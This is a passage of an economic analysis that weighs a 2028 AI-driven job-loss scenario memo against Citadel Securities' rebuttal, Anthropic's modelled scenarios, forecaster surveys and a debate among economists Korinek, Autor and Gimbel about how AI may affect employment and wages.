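CitriniResearch's memo, dated June 2028, is also "a scenario, not a prediction", according to its preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces. In Lichtenberg's summary, American unemployment reaches 10.2% and share prices fall 38%. Companies replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. The people they dismiss spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut staff too. Some former high earners stop paying their mortgages, and software companies default on their loans because customers now build their own software.

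Unemployment reaches 11.9% in Anthropic's extreme scenario, higher than in CitriniResearch's story, yet output is a third larger than it would be without AI. The outcomes differ because CitriniResearch's story includes a fall in spending, which Korinek and colleagues left out of their model. Their model therefore can't confirm or refute that story.

Two days after the memo appeared, Frank Flight answered it in Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). He first disputes the speed of the layoffs it describes. In early 2026, job advertisements for software engineers were 11% higher than a year before, and the share of people using AI at work every day was stable. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the remaining users gain less. Flight argues that AI could improve itself quickly without firms adopting it any faster.

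The payroll records for the rest of the period mostly support Flight, since they show weaker hiring of young people and few dismissals. The S-curve is a weaker argument, because its early part also accelerates and its shape alone doesn't show how close the plateau is. The figure for daily use counts people, so it would miss the hundred agents that one employee leaves running overnight.

Flight is right that profits don't vanish. Suppose automation moves $100 of income from workers, who would have spent $90 of it, to shareholders, who spend $40. Consumption falls by $50, but total spending falls only if nobody invests that $50 and the government doesn't tax and spend it. In 2026 companies were investing heavily in data centres, and such investment can replace lost consumption. But it could fall quickly if investors lost confidence.

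He adds that output can't rise while total spending collapses, because national accounts define the two as equal. This rules out the memo's "Ghost GDP", output that never reaches consumers, at least as a description of the whole economy. A slump is still possible, because the accounts also balance when output and spending fall together.

The memo's claim that the spiral has no natural brake is the hardest to defend. If every 100 jobs lost to AI led to another 40 lost through weaker spending, then another 16, and so on, the total would level off at about 167. Losses would grow without limit only if each round were at least as large as the one before. Firms do cut costs when sales fall, which would make later rounds larger, but they also have less work to automate and less money to spend on AI.

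Cheaper labour would also slow the shift to AI, but only slightly. If an hour of the analyst's time cost $40 instead of $60, a 15-minute check would cost $10 instead of $15, and the success rate at which the AI pays for itself would rise only from 0.30 to 0.325. A rising price of compute, Flight's other limit, would also mainly keep people doing the tasks where AI saves little.

Flight doesn't discuss mortgages or private loans. The memo's product manager, whose pay has fallen to $45,000 a year ($3,750 a month before tax), could easily default. A few such defaults would not threaten a $13 trillion mortgage market, but the loss of a fifth of cognitive jobs might. Neither the reply nor Anthropic's model includes a banking system, so neither can test this.

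Flight concludes that a lasting slump would require much faster adoption, near-total replacement of workers, hardly any new investment, unlimited compute and no response from governments. These conditions are too strict, because they describe a permanent collapse in demand when two or three bad years would be enough for most of the memo's scenario. American unemployment came close to 10% after the 2008 financial crisis without any wave of automation.

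One possibility between a crash and a boom is that output per person grows while wages stagnate, as happened in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. The economic historian Robert Allen named that period the Engels' pause, and Lichtenberg reports that Allen thinks the United States and Britain have been in another one since the early 1970s. Anthropic's substantial scenario is similar, with GDP 8.3% higher and total pay only 1.4% higher. Such a change would be easy to overlook because nothing collapses.

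### What a forecast is about

Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap, because both questions were about what would be possible, not what firms would do.

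Part of the gap may come from how the survey posed its questions. Researchers who estimated when all jobs would be automated had first considered particular occupations, such as surgeon, which may have brought harder cases to mind. The dates were also unstable, as the same group's survey had produced 2060 and 2164 a year earlier. The forecasts show what researchers thought before AI agents could finish tasks that take people hours, and they are of little use for predicting when anything will happen.

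More recent surveys ask about the economy as well as the technology. By April 2026, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities had surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting. All three groups expected significant progress in AI. Chandar, one of 16 economists on a Wall Street Journal panel, reports in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that all of them expected AI to raise productivity. Five expected a net loss of jobs, eight no change and two a gain.

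Chandar was one of the five but did not expect a "jobs bloodbath". Acemoglu was also one of the five, although his published estimate of AI's effect on output is close to Anthropic's modest scenario. His two views are consistent if AI displaces people without saving much.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. About 39% expected AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, while 40% said it never would. The typical respondent expected AI to be able to do six of eight named tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only two-fifths of what it could do. With these answers, the model gave results close to the substantial scenario. Only 3,259 people answered every question the calculation needed, and they may have stronger views about AI than the rest.

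Technology leaders have predicted other outcomes. According to Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, the investor Vinod Khosla predicted that AI would replace 80% of jobs by 2030, and Musk has said that it will make work "optional". Khosla's prediction is about displacement and can be checked in 2030. Musk's has no date, and work could become optional for people with enough money even while employers still wanted to hire them.

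The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the boldest recent forecast with both a date and a probability. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its forecasters all think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

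The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one AI company. That estimate and this year's results in mathematics both point to faster progress than most people expected. But an AI laboratory is close to the best case for such gains, because its staff know the tools and can test much of the output by running it. Medicine and management, where results take longer to judge, may not speed up as quickly. The size of the revision also suggests that the next one could be large, in either direction.

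The forecasters give at least a one-in-three chance that by 2028 AI will be more capable than in the scenario Korinek and colleagues call extreme, where it can affect about 80% of cognitive work by 2030. But they forecast what AI can do, and jobs also depend on how much people use it. If AI could do all cognitive work in 2030 and people used it for 60% of that work, it would do more than the scenario's 48%. If they used it for a fifth, it would do less than half as much as in the scenario. Even if machines surpassed every expert, people in Restrepo's long-run model would still earn a wage, set by the compute their work saves.

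### Three economists and the same evidence

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal published a debate between the economists Anton Korinek, David Autor and Martha Gimbel on whether an AI jobs apocalypse was coming. All three had the same evidence, which showed fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI, few dismissals and small changes in pay. Their disagreement fits an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, which reduces the debate over AI and jobs to two questions: when AI will do many work tasks reliably, and how strongly and quickly the economy will create new jobs.

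Korinek is the most worried. He has said it's possible that "labor itself becomes optional for the economy" if artificial general intelligence is achieved. He and his co-authors think the quiet labour market is consistent with either modest change or the first stage of extreme change. He was also affiliated with the Anthropic Institute that month, according to the title page of his Bank of England lecture, *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), though he said the views in the lecture were his own.

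His reading is hard to refute today because data showing little disruption are consistent with it, but it will become easier to test. The formulas in the Anthropic paper imply that AI takes part in about 1.4% of American work tasks now, and would take part in about 2% at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7% in the extreme one. Korinek told Brown (2026), in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, that the next year or two will show how fast AI improves and spreads and how much it raises productivity. A figure near 2% in 2028 should make him doubt the extreme scenario, as should evidence that people who lose office jobs move into other work as easily as before.

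Autor puts more weight on what technology adds. MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* quotes him from the debate as saying that technology automates expertise, complements it and creates new kinds. On the account he developed with Thompson, a few years of weak hiring in jobs exposed to AI don't show that expertise is losing its value, because AI may be removing the easy parts of some jobs and the hard parts of others. He should change his mind if pay fell even in occupations where AI had taken only the easy parts, or if machines took over new specialities before people could earn a premium from them. Either would undermine the mechanism that has restored the value of human skill after earlier waves of automation.

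Gimbel, a co-founder of the Yale Budget Lab, is less interested in where the economy ends up. She told the Oman Observer that the pressing question about a technological shock is "how painful is it going to be?" In 2025 the Budget Lab compared changes in the mix of American occupations with those that followed computers and the internet, and found no discernible disruption from AI. On this reading, the lack of disruption so far is a meaningful result, whereas Korinek mostly attributes it to timing.

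Her view should shift if the mix of occupations began to change much faster than it did in those earlier periods, or if people who lost jobs took far longer to find new ones. Longer job searches would matter more to her question than any benchmark score, but they would be hard to interpret. An ordinary recession also lengthens the search for work, and Brown notes that unrelated economic shocks could hide the early signs of whichever scenario is unfolding.
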